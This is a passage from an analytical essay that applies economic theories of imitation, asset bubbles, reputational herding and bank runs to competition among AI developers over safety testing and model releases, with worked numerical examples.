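*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended Vega-Redondo's theorem to a wider class of games that includes contests for a prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) found that evolution can even lead contestants to spend more in total than the prize is worth. *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* (Sano, 2009) objected that such imitation is implausible, because people wouldn't keep copying behaviour that left them worse off than staying out. The objection doesn't apply to the toy contest, where imitators still expect to gain.

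In theory, Vega-Redondo's prediction need not hold if one firm has slightly lower fixed costs. Apesteguia and colleagues show that such a firm can remain the most profitable after changing its output in either direction. Others will then copy it, so any common level of output can arise. In their laboratory markets, however, a cost advantage made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 units without it and 34.7 with it, and profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level in both cases.

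People may stop copying the most profitable player when they have enough time to learn. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran similar markets for 1,200 rounds instead of the usual 50 or so. Players competed fiercely for the first 50 rounds, but output then fell below the equilibrium level and towards the level that maximises joint profit. The players seem to have switched to two other simple rules: they matched the others' average output, and they continued any change that had raised their own profit and reversed any that had lowered it. Matching then held output down, because others quickly copied any increase. Rules of thumb can therefore sustain restraint, but these players had hundreds of harmless rounds to learn how.

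### When is copying a sensible rule?

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag looked for the best simple rule for people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. These people have little memory, and between choices each may see how one other person did. Among rules that raise average payoffs whatever the odds of each outcome, the best is to copy someone who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

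The size of the payoff gap matters when failures are rare and severe. Suppose careful work always yields 1, while careless work yields 2 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 20, for an average of −0.2. If people always copy whoever did better, a careful person who meets a careless one switches 90% of the time, so carelessness spreads. Schlag's rule weights each switch by the payoff gap, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for switching to carelessness and 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 for switching to care, so care spreads.

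The Fermi rule behaves like Schlag's when selection is weak. As selection gets stronger, the probability of copying someone who did better approaches 1, so a huge loss counts for little more than a moderate one. If the strength of selection, β, is 1 and people compare actual results instead of averages, carelessness spreads in this example.

Schlag's result applies when everyone faces the same odds and one person's choice doesn't change another's payoff. It could justify copying a rival's choice of programming tools, for example, but not its speed in a race, because a developer that speeds up can gain by taking the prize from others.

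### Between calculation and imitation

Two other theories assume that people calculate, but imperfectly. In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often than worse ones and know that others make mistakes too. The usual formula has the same form as the Fermi rule, but a player compares the expected payoffs of its own actions instead of comparing itself with a rival.

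In the race with a 70% chance of disaster, if each team's sensitivity to payoffs (β) is 0.1, the only equilibrium is for each team to be safe about 13% of the time. If β is 1, there is also an equilibrium in which both are almost always safe. Joint safety is possible only when errors are small, because with larger errors each team has to worry that the other will be unsafe by mistake.

Level-k reasoning, a model that Rosemarie Nagel and others developed in the 1990s, assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, often at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. At a 70% risk, a level-1 team expects 25 from being safe and 33.75 from being unsafe, so it chooses to be unsafe, as do all higher levels. At 90%, level 1 and all higher levels choose to be safe. The dividing line is 78%, the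 same as for imitation, but it falls to 67% if people assume that a level-0 developer would instinctively be careful.

Level-k reasoning and some theories of fully rational choice can also predict rates of unsafe conduct between 67% and 78%, so rates in that range would not prove that developers imitate. Imitators differ in that they respond to a rival's results. A level-k developer might release before its rival because it expects the rival to release, while an imitator waits to see the rival succeed.

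### Can a handful of companies evolve?

Critics can object that a few companies facing a single disaster are nothing like an evolving population. Small numbers turn out to make imitation more dangerous. For a population of *Z* teams, the payoff formulas in *To regulate or not* imply that safe conduct has the advantage only when

*pᵣ* > 1 − (*Z* − 2)/(*s*(3*Z* − 2)).

With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 78% for a very large population but 85% for five teams. With only two teams, safe conduct never has the advantage, because an unsafe team always looks more successful than the safe rival it has beaten.

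A more serious problem is that the formulas assume imitators respond to average payoffs that already include the losses from disasters. Before the first disaster, nobody has seen such a loss. At a 90% risk of disaster, an unsafe team racing a safe one earns 15 on average, but one that has so far avoided disaster shows a payoff of 150. Developers that copy visible success would then copy unsafe conduct at any level of risk, including levels at which the model predicts safe conduct.

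Han and colleagues use evolution to represent social learning, so their model doesn't require companies to die out. It describes races for supremacy in a particular field, where a disaster sets back the team responsible. They offer it as a baseline because data on the real race are scarce. Cimpeanu and colleagues add that the Fermi rule covers a wide range of behaviour, including patterns measured in laboratories. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a fitted version reproduced the direction in which greater risk changed people's choices.

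The reply is convincing for failures that companies survive and others can observe, such as data leaks or products that customers reject, but weak for a catastrophe that happens only once. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that Han co-wrote, also acknowledges that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect the influence of users' trust and public scandals.

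### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe teams can slow down an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but doing so also slows them down. If the penalty stops both teams from making any progress, safe teams that punish have the advantage over unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. Weaker penalties also help. When the risk is low, however, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppresses unsafe work that would have made the teams better off.

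Safe teams can also reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge. If a reward adds *g* to the recipient's speed and subtracts *k* from the giver's, teams that give rewards are risk dominant over unsafe ones when *pᵣ* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3*s*). With *g* = 3, *k* = 1.5 and *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 44%. Givers remain rare because safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than they do, but givers still help safe conduct replace unsafe conduct. Punishment usually works at least as well in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when a technology's risk is still unknown, because rewards don't suppress risk-taking when the risk is low.

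Voluntary pledges are another way to avoid penalising every risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of teams that can agree to work safely and punish only those that break the agreement. At low risk, most teams work unsafely and make no pledge. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams pledge, work safely with others that pledge, punish those that break the agreement, and work unsafely against any that refuse to pledge. When punishment is inefficient, some teams make the pledge and break it. A safety policy that a company can rewrite by itself is closer to a pledge with no penalty for breaking it.

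If developers copy whichever rival is most successful, what they can see also matters. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, players in two earlier experiments settled at the rational equilibrium when they knew just enough to work out their best responses, but competed more fiercely when they could also see their rivals' choices and profits. Publishing rivals' revenue and user numbers could therefore speed up a race among imitators, although Fudenberg and Koh found that seeing a rival's progress sooner can help rational developers pace themselves. Reports of accidents and near misses would be more useful to imitators, because they show some of the dangers of unsafe work before a disaster happens.

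## Why do informed investors join a bubble, and do AI developers resemble them?

Developers that copy visible success may not know the risk they are taking, but investors in a bubble often do. A bubble is a price that stays above what an asset's future earnings can justify, and some of the best-informed investors buy at that price anyway. AI developers that warn about the speed of their industry but keep releasing models look rather similar. Economists' explanations of bubbles range from those in which no investor makes a mistake to those in which almost all of them do.

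### Paying too much in order to resell

In a rational bubble, investors overpay for an asset only because they expect to resell it for even more. Suppose a share's future dividends are worth 100 today but the share sells for 150, so the bubble is 50. Investors could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year. To make the share worth holding, the bubble must grow by 31% each year it survives, because 1.05/0.8 = 1.3125. After a year, it is worth 65.6 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. The average is 52.5, which is 5% more than 50.

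A bubble of this kind can't have a known end, because nobody would overpay on the last day. Nobody would then overpay the day before in the hope of reselling, and so on back to the present. Fudenberg and Koh applied the same backward induction to developers.

### Why investors ride a bubble they could burst

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, explain how a bubble can last even though it must end and rational investors have enough money to end it sooner. They assume that some other traders are overconfident and keep pushing the price up. The rational investors then face a problem of timing:

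1. At a random moment, the price starts to exceed the asset's real value.
2. The rational investors discover this one after another. None of them knows whether she found out early or late.
3. The bubble bursts once a minimum share of them have sold. One seller is too small to move the price.
4. An investor does best by selling just before the crash. If she sells much earlier she misses the growth, and if she sells too late she loses everything she gained from the bubble.
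5. Each investor therefore keeps her shares for a while after finding out, because she thinks that too few others are ready to sell.

An informed investor sells when *hβ* = *g* − *r*. Here *h* is her estimate of the hazard rate of a crash, *β* is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out, *g* is the price's growth rate and *r* is the interest rate. The difference *g* − *r* is what she gains by staying invested. Fudenberg and Koh's rule for when a developer should stop has the same form, except that a disaster wipes out everything, so *β* is 1.

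Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives formulas for how long the ride lasts. Let the price grow 50 percentage points a year faster than the interest rate, while the real value grows at the interest rate. Let the overpricing have a 10% chance per year of beginning, and assume that the bubble would not burst by itself before reaching the sizes shown. The formulas then give:

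| Time until all investors know | Share who must sell | Wait after finding out | Time from first overpricing to crash | Bubble's share of the price at the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 10.6 months | 28.6 months | 70% |
| 3 years | 60% | 20.0 months | 41.6 months | 82% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0.7 months | 6.7 months | 24% |

In the first row, half the investors know about the bubble after 18 months, which is enough investors to burst it. They wait, and 79% know by the time of the crash. In the second row, every investor has known for more than five months when the bubble bursts.

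Knowing that an asset is overpriced is not enough to make an investor sell, because selling early is costly unless others sell too. If all the investors knew exactly when the overpricing began, and knew that the others knew, each would try to sell just before the rest and the bubble could not grow. But if the news takes three years to reach everyone, another three years must pass before everyone knows that all the others have heard it.

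Public news can burst a bubble by giving investors a moment to sell together, even if it contains nothing new about the asset. A sudden fall in the price can do the same. A date that everyone could foresee does not, because investors have already allowed for it. Investors must also agree on which news matters. Abreu and Brunnermeier recall that American trade figures moved markets in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s traders ignored those figures and listened to Alan Greenspan, the head of the central bank.

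A failed attempt to sell together strengthens the bubble. If investors sell in response to a piece of news and the price holds, they learn that the overpricing started later than they feared and that fewer investors know about it. Even those who had sold earlier buy back in.

### Joining in to protect a career

Investors in this model ride the bubble for their own profit, but professional managers invest other people's money and can lose clients by staying out. Julian Robertson of the hedge fund Tiger refused to buy technology stocks in the late 1990s because he thought them overpriced. His returns fell behind those of funds that held the stocks, and Tiger closed. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, also thought them overpriced but bought them, and resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. He said he had expected the boom to last a little longer.

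David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built a model of such pressure in 1990. Two managers, A and B, decide in turn whether to invest in similar projects. Some managers are able and others are not, but they don't know which they are. Outsiders see each decision and how each project turns out, and use both to judge the managers. The managers care only about this judgement.

Scharfstein and Stein argued that manager B copies manager A because able managers tend to see the same evidence. If B disagrees with A, outsiders suspect that at least one of them is not able. If both make the same mistake, outsiders can blame bad luck that misled even able managers.

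*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that manager B will usually copy manager A even when their evidence is independent. Suppose half of all managers are able. An able manager's private test of a project is right 90% of the time, and any other manager's is right 50% of the time. A randomly chosen manager's test is therefore right 70% of the time. Before any test, a project has a 60% chance of success.

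A's good test raises the chance of success to 78%, so A invests. B's bad test brings it back down to 60%. If B holds back because of the bad test, the most likely result is a success that makes B look wrong. Outsiders who assumed that each decision revealed the manager's test result would, on average, put the chance that B is able at 45% if B invested and 36% if B held back. B therefore invests whatever the test shows. Outsiders can work this out, so they learn nothing from B's decision and still put the chance that B is able at 50%.

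If success earns the company 1 and failure loses it 2, B has invested at an expected loss of 0.2. (If failure lost only 1, the investment would be profitable.) B ignores the size of the loss because outsiders judge only whether B was right, so B would invest even if failure lost the company 200.

Scharfstein and Stein needed correlated evidence only because their assumptions, in an example like this one, amount to even starting odds. At even odds, B's bad test would exactly cancel A's good one and leave B indifferent, so correlation would be enough to make B copy A. At other odds, B can have a reason to copy without correlated evidence.

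John Maynard Keynes had described the motive in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he wrote that failing conventionally does less harm to a person's reputation than succeeding unconventionally.

Managers may also gain from a bubble even if they don't care about their reputation. Franklin Allen and Gary Gorton showed in 1993 that a manager who shares in profits but not in losses may buy overpriced assets even when they risk being the last to hold them. If a manager takes 20% of any gain, a bet equally likely to win 100 or lose 120 earns the manager 10 on average and costs the clients 20.

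### Bubbles that depend on error

In another group of models, rational investors help to create the overpricing. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann studied markets with positive-feedback traders, who buy after a price has risen. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110. Speculators who expect the feedback traders to follow buy until the price is 115. The feedback traders see the rise and buy the next day at 120, and the speculators sell to them. The speculators make no mistake, but by anticipating other people's mistakes they push the price further from the share's value.

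Historians and psychologists of markets give error a larger role. In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), Charles Kindleberger described bubbles that begin with a "displacement", a real improvement such as a new technology. Profits attract buyers, lenders supply them with credit, and people who had never speculated join in because they see others getting rich. His examples include Isaac Newton, who sold his South Sea Company shares in 1720 at a profit of £3,500, bought back in as the price kept rising, and lost £20,000. Robert Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) blamed the technology bubble on euphoria among individual investors, which newspapers and television encouraged with constant stories about rising prices.

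Newton's second purchase could be explained as herd behaviour or as a rational choice. An investor who returns after selling too early may be envious and confused, or may have concluded from the bubble's survival that it will last a while longer. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the investor believed and whether the purchases made money.

### Did informed investors know what they were doing?

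Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined 53 managers of hedge funds, private funds that are among the most sophisticated investors in the market. They tracked the managers' shareholdings from 1998 to 2000 using the quarterly reports that American law required of large managers. They looked at the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

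In March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked, such technology stocks made up 31% of the hedge funds' shareholdings but 21% of the whole market. The funds' reports left out short positions, which pay off when a price falls, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated these from the funds' returns and found that they did not offset the bets on technology.

The managers' timing suggests that they had noticed the bubble. They tended to cut their holdings of a stock before its price collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings showed no such advantage. The funds had reduced their technology holdings in early 1999, but when the bubble continued, they raised them from 16% to 29% of their portfolios in a single quarter. Investors in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model also buy back in when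 their selling fails to burst the bubble.

But the sample is small, and these managers held only about 0.3% of American shares, so they could hardly have burst the bubble by themselves. We also can't tell from the holdings whether a manager rode the bubble for profit or for fear of losing clients.

Hoare's Bank in London is a clearer case, because its partners were investing for themselves. Temin and Voth (2004), in *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, used daily records of the bank's share trades. They argue that the bank knew the South Sea Company was overpriced in 1720 and bought its shares anyway, although neither restrictions on short selling nor conflicts between managers and owners constrained it.

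Temin and Voth's *Banking as an emerging technology* reports that South Sea stock made up 14% of the bank's assets in June 1720. The bank valued the shares at about 250 each, roughly what it had paid, when the market price was 765. The shares would have been about a third of its assets at market prices, if the rest were worth their book value. The partners sold most of the shares in time, and in November 1721 withdrew more than £27,000 of trading profits. They had joined the bubble even though they were liable for the bank's debts with everything they owned, presumably because they expected to sell before it burst.

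Laboratory markets show that people can create a bubble even when they know what an asset is worth. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) let people trade an asset for 15 periods. It paid a random dividend after each period, and everyone knew the odds. If the average dividend is 24 cents, for example, the asset is worth $3.60 at the start and loses 24 cents in value each period.

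Prices formed bubbles in 14 of 22 experiments. Because the asset had a fixed final period, these can't have been rational bubbles. Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience, and Smith and colleagues report that prices converged early on the rational level in only 4 of 26 experiments, all with experienced traders. In the other markets, at least one trader must have been mistaken, but not necessarily all of them. A trader who understands the dividends may still overpay if she expects to resell to a more confused buyer.

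*Fool's Gold* (Rao, Greve and Davis, 2001) found evidence that professionals who imitate their peers make mistakes. It examined which Nasdaq companies stock analysts chose to cover. Analysts tended to begin covering a company soon after their peers had done so. Those who followed their peers in this way were especially likely to overestimate the company's future profits and later to stop covering it.

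A rational information cascade does not easily explain this, because followers who allow for how thin the evidence is should not be too optimistic on average. The analysts seem to have read too much into each other's choices, as people with redundancy neglect would. Reputational herding might explain why they started coverage together but not, by itself, why the late arrivals were more optimistic than other analysts.

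### Is spending on AI a bubble?

AI has its own investment boom, mostly in data centres and chips. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4% of the American economy, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s.

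One argument for this spending is that building too little is riskier for a company than building too much. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper from an Indian think tank, argues that a firm that falls behind may not survive, while one that overinvests only loses money. Suppose unneeded data centres would cost a company 100 and a shortage would cost it 500. It should build if the chance of needing them is more than one in six. An executive who is 80% sure that the money will be wasted can therefore be right to spend it, even with no plan to sell to someone more foolish.

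A firm can fall behind only if a rival moves ahead, so its loss from a shortage of data centres depends on what rivals do. Suppose a shortage would cost it 500 if rivals build and only 50 if they don't. Building then makes sense at any chance of needing the data centres above 17% if rivals build, but only above 67% if they don't. Firms that put the chance between those figures are in a coordination game, and each builds because the others do. Takshashila instead describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, which would mean that each firm builds whatever its rivals do and that none is copying another.

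Economists disagree about what the totals mean. Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms are maximising their value and infer the firms' expectations from their spending. They calculate that the investment planned through 2027 makes sense if the AI sector's productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7. Their method can't be used to test whether the firms are herding, because it assumes no herding.

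*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, instead models a contest for a few dominant positions, in which firms can overinvest without being irrational. Spending that wins customers from a rival is profitable for the firm but adds little for society. In the model, fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or around three times if demand responds less to price. They also commit money early to get ahead, which makes a bust more likely.

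The contest between AI firms also weakens Wachter and Wachter's inference. They treat the whole AI sector as a single investor, so they leave out returns that one firm takes from another. If those returns are large, rational firms would spend as much as they do now even if they expected productivity to rise less than Wachter and Wachter infer.

Servaas Storm takes a harsher view. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025) predicted that the attempt to reach superintelligence by adding data and computing power must fail, and that the data-centre bubble will pop. AI systems have improved enormously since then, which counts against the technical half of the argument, but the financial half could still be right. As Takshashila points out, whether the technology works and whether today's investments pay off are separate questions, and railways outlasted many of the companies that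 built them. The answer may also differ between parts of the industry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that no single test can settle the matter, and that researchers should examine prices, adoption and capital needs separately for each layer, from chips to applications.

None of this shows that developers release models too early. A company that overspends on chips can use them to test its models thoroughly, and spending little doesn't prevent reckless releases. Different companies may also make the spending and release decisions. Wachter and Wachter base part of their estimate for Amazon on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips, so Amazon carries much of the financial risk while the developers decide what to release.

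Spending could still affect releases through debt and expectations. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres needs revenue soon, which makes each month of testing more expensive. This would change its payoffs, and a careful developer would respond as readily as an impulsive one.

### A risky release has no buyer

Abreu and Brunnermeier suggested that their model might apply to investment in research and development, and parts of it fit AI. Developers may conclude one after another that the race has become too dangerous, without knowing how many rivals agree. Each may carry on because it expects the others to. But risky releases differ from financial bubbles in four ways.

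An investor can sell an overpriced share and leave the loss to the buyer, but a developer can't escape the consequences of a release by selling it to someone else. Founders, employees and early shareholders may be able to sell their shares at a high price while the race continues. They resemble investors in a bubble much more closely, although they are selling a claim on the company's profits rather than the release itself.

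Investors also hope to sell before the crash, as the partners at Hoare's Bank did. A developer that stops the week before a catastrophe still suffers it along with everyone else. This gives developers less reason to stop than investors have to sell, even though it might seem to make them more careful. In the selling rule *hβ* = *g* − *r*, an investor who sells avoids the whole expected loss, but a developer that stops while its rivals continue avoids only the danger it was adding itself. If five developers contribute equally to the hazard, one that stops alone avoids only a fifth of the expected loss.

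AI developers also differ from investors in how other participants' exits affect them. In a bubble, other people's sales cause the crash, so each investor fears being the last to sell, and this fear limits how long the bubble can last. When other AI developers stop, the danger falls and the remaining ones may gain customers, so no developer has to hurry to stop before the others. A race can therefore last longer than a bubble whose participants are equally worried.

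Finally, the losers in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model are overconfident traders who chose to buy, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never used it or invested in it. For this reason, the argument that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting fails for releases. Suppose a developer loses 500 by holding back a safe model, while an unsafe release does 5,000 of damage. If the developer counts all the damage, it should release only when it is at least 91% sure that the model is safe. If it bears only 100 of the damage itself, it expects to gain from releasing whenever it is more than 17% sure.

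Of the explanations for why informed investors join a bubble, reputational herding applies best to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on reselling an asset or getting out before a crash. Studies of investors make it plausible that AI executives copy rivals to protect their reputations, but only evidence from inside the companies could show that they do.

### Ending the ride

If developers are like investors who privately know that a bubble exists, they need to learn about each other's doubts. In the numerical example above, if half of the investors must sell to burst the bubble, shortening the time it takes for everyone to learn of it from three years to one reduces the bubble from 70% of the price to 24%. Developers could compare their estimates of the danger as soon as they have them, or use an unexpected accident as a signal to slow down together.

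A failed call for a pause could do harm. If one developer proposes a pause and nobody joins, the others may conclude that few of their rivals are worried, even if many are. It would be safer to establish privately that enough developers are willing to pause before any of them calls for one publicly. And if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, learning of each other's doubts won't make them pause.

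Managers who copy to protect their reputations need a chance to commit to a decision before they see what others do. In the example of A and B, suppose B has to decide without knowing A's choice. A bad test then lowers B's estimate of success from 60% to 39%, and holding back becomes the better way to look able, by 46% to 35%. A developer can't avoid hearing about a rival's release, but it can have its safety staff record a recommendation before then and make executives explain any later change to the board. Directors would also have to ask how much harm a mistake would do, which the managers in the model never consider.

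Changing how managers are paid could correct the motive that Allen and Gorton describe. If a manager who receives 20% of gains also bore 20% of losses, the bet between winning 100 and losing 120 would cost the manager 2 on average instead of earning 10. For AI, the losses would have to include harm to outsiders, or executives would still gain from releases that are profitable for the company and dangerous for everyone else. Sharing losses may deter AI developers even though the partners of Hoare's Bank rode a bubble with all their wealth at stake, because developers can't sell out as the partners could.

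If developers copy risky releases because of errors in judgment, experience may help, as it did in the laboratory markets. But developers could gain that experience only from failures small enough to survive.

Limits on borrowing might restrain a boom in data centres, but their effect on releases is uncertain. A developer short of money might drop a risky project, or it might cut its safety staff and release sooner to earn revenue. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

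## What do theories of bank runs and panics say about sudden rushes?

Investors stay in a bubble because they think too few others are ready to sell, whereas depositors in a bank run hurry to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Depositors can cause a run even when they are calm and reason correctly, though it looks like mass hysteria. Developers might likewise rush out their models because they expect rivals to do so.

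### A run in which nobody makes a mistake

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) argues that banks are exposed to runs by the same service that makes them useful. A bank invests its customers' money for the long term but lets them withdraw it at any time. People who don't know when they will need cash value this, but because the money is invested, the bank can't pay everyone at once.

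In a numerical example from Diamond's (2007) *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, which invests all of it. Each unit returns 2 if the bank holds it to the end, but only 1 if the bank sells early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises to pay 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share what is left at the end.

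If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 units to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, so the 75 people who waited get 1.81 each. With more early withdrawals, less remains:

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

A depositor who doesn't need her money early should wait if she expects at most 56 withdrawals. If she expects more, she should hurry to get 1.28 while the bank can still pay. It is therefore an equilibrium for only 25 people to withdraw, and also for everyone to withdraw, and nothing in the model determines which will happen. Diamond and Dybvig write that the outcome could depend on a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots, as long as everyone sees the same thing.

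Small doubts don't start a run, because a depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still leaves their money in the bank. A run requires an event that nearly everyone sees and knows others have seen. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it.

### How slight uncertainty selects one outcome

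A theory that allows both calm and panic can't predict which will occur. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, resolved this ambiguity for games with two players and two actions. In a global game, players don't know the exact payoffs, and each has a slightly wrong private estimate of them. Carlsson and van Damme proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant action.

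Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the proof with two investors, and the same steps work for the coordination game between Test and Release. Suppose that releasing has an extra cost *x* to the developer, perhaps from legal liability. A developer's payoffs are then:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 3 | 1 |
| **Release** | 2.5 − *x* | 2 − *x* |

The original game has *x* = 0. If both developers knew *x* exactly, joint testing and joint release would both be equilibria for any *x* between −0.5 and 1, where a negative *x* is an extra benefit. Suppose instead that each developer has only its own estimate of *x*, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and no other reason to expect one value over another.

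1. A developer whose estimate is above 1 tests, because testing is better whatever its rival does.
2. A developer whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks that its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. It therefore gives the rival at least a 50% chance of testing, which makes testing worth at least 0.75 more than releasing. A developer with a slightly lower estimate will test too.
3. The rival reasons the same way, so each developer can count on the other to test at somewhat lower estimates than before. This makes testing the better choice at estimates that are lower still. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower edge of the testing range moves from 1 to 0.83, then to 0.71, then to 0.62.
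4. The edge stops at 0.25. A developer right at the edge always thinks its rival is equally likely to test or release, and at 0.25 both actions are worth 2 to such a developer.
5. The same argument works from the other end. Below −0.5, releasing is better whatever the rival does, and the range in which developers release spreads upwards until it also reaches 0.25.

A developer therefore tests if its estimate of *x* is above 0.25 and releases if it is below. In the original game, where *x* is 0, two developers whose estimates have small errors both release, even though both would prefer that they both test. A developer in that game needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will test before testing itself, but a developer at the edge of the testing range can never be more than half sure.

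Few executives would go through all these steps, but Morris and Shin show that a manager can reach the same choice by estimating *x*, assuming that the rival is equally likely to release or hold back, and picking the better action. Simple imitation rules also favour the risk-dominant action, so we can't tell from a sudden joint release whether developers reasoned carefully or crudely. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* reports that this way of choosing between equilibria has strong experimental support.

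Goldstein and Pauzner applied the method to banks in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*. In their model, depositors have slightly different information about the bank's investments, and a run happens only if the prospects of those investments fall below a threshold. Most of these runs are still panics, because the depositors would have waited if they had expected others to, but the bank's condition determines what they expect of each other.

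The threshold can be high enough for sound banks to suffer runs. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a depositor at the threshold thinks every number of withdrawals, from only those who need cash to everyone, is equally likely. With Diamond's numbers, that depositor would get an average of 0.89 by waiting and 1.24 by withdrawing. Depositors who decide by the average payoff would run even though the bank's investments are certain to double.

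### Why public news has so much influence

The argument for a single threshold holds only if private estimates are accurate enough relative to public information. Suppose developers also see a public forecast of *x* with a standard deviation of 0.3. By Morris and Shin's formula, a single threshold is guaranteed only if the private estimates have a standard deviation below about 0.2. If they are less accurate, developers rely so heavily on the forecast that joint testing and joint release can both be equilibria again.

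Even when the threshold is unique, public news affects behaviour in two ways. It changes each developer's estimate of *x*, and it lets each developer know what its rival has read. Suppose the private standard deviation is 0.15. If the public forecast is 0.4, a developer tests as long as its overall estimate, which combines the forecast with its private evidence, is above −0.10. If the forecast is 0.1, it tests only if its overall estimate is above 0.60. Two developers with the same overall estimate of 0.3 would therefore test if the forecast were 0.4 and release if it were 0.1.

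Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers say things everyone already knows. Developers' strong reaction to a widely reported launch could also be rational, even if the report told them nothing new about the technology.

### Contagious fear or weak banks?

An older tradition regards panics as contagious fear, the blind following that Devenow and Welch compare to the behaviour of lemmings. If fear alone explained runs, or if sunspots or similar accidents decided which equilibrium occurred, runs would strike sound banks about as often as weak ones. The threshold model predicts more runs on weak banks.

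Historical evidence supports the threshold model on this point. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used large language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs were considerably more likely at weak banks, but they also happened at strong ones, especially after bad news about the economy or the banking system.

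Most runs did not cause the bank to fail. Blockworks' *It's a wonderful bank*, citing the study, reports that even among banks with very weak finances, only 59% failed after a run. According to Correia and colleagues, strong banks survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

Runs also explain few of the failures that did occur. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined the causes that the national bank regulator recorded for failures from 1865 to 1937. The regulator attributed less than 2% of them to runs or shortages of cash. Economic conditions, losses on assets and fraud were much more common causes.

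A regulator might wrongly conclude that a bank ruined by a run was already doomed, because a run forces a bank to sell its investments cheaply. In Diamond's example, a run turns investments that would have been worth 200 into 100. But *Failing Banks* (2026), also by Correia, Luck and Verner, reports that simple measures from published accounts made failures highly predictable. A later run can't have caused losses already in those accounts. Their *Why Do Banks Fail* adds that depositors seem slow to react to information about a bank's condition, which doesn't suggest that they were always about to panic.

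Correia and colleagues conclude that small shocks are less able to bring down a healthy bank than the self-fulfilling theory suggests. This is convincing for American banks as they operated. But the strong banks survived partly by reassuring depositors or temporarily refusing to pay them, so the record doesn't show whether they would have survived without doing either.

If developers behave like these depositors, a rumour alone will rarely start a rush. A rumour would matter most when releasing early is already almost worthwhile, for example because safeguards are nearly finished or a lone release would bring little liability.

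### One launch, or a rumour of one

Suppose five developers play the coordination game, and each one's payoff changes in proportion to how many of its four rivals test. A developer should test if it expects at least two-thirds of them to test, which, before anyone has released, means thinking each rival is at least 67% likely to test.

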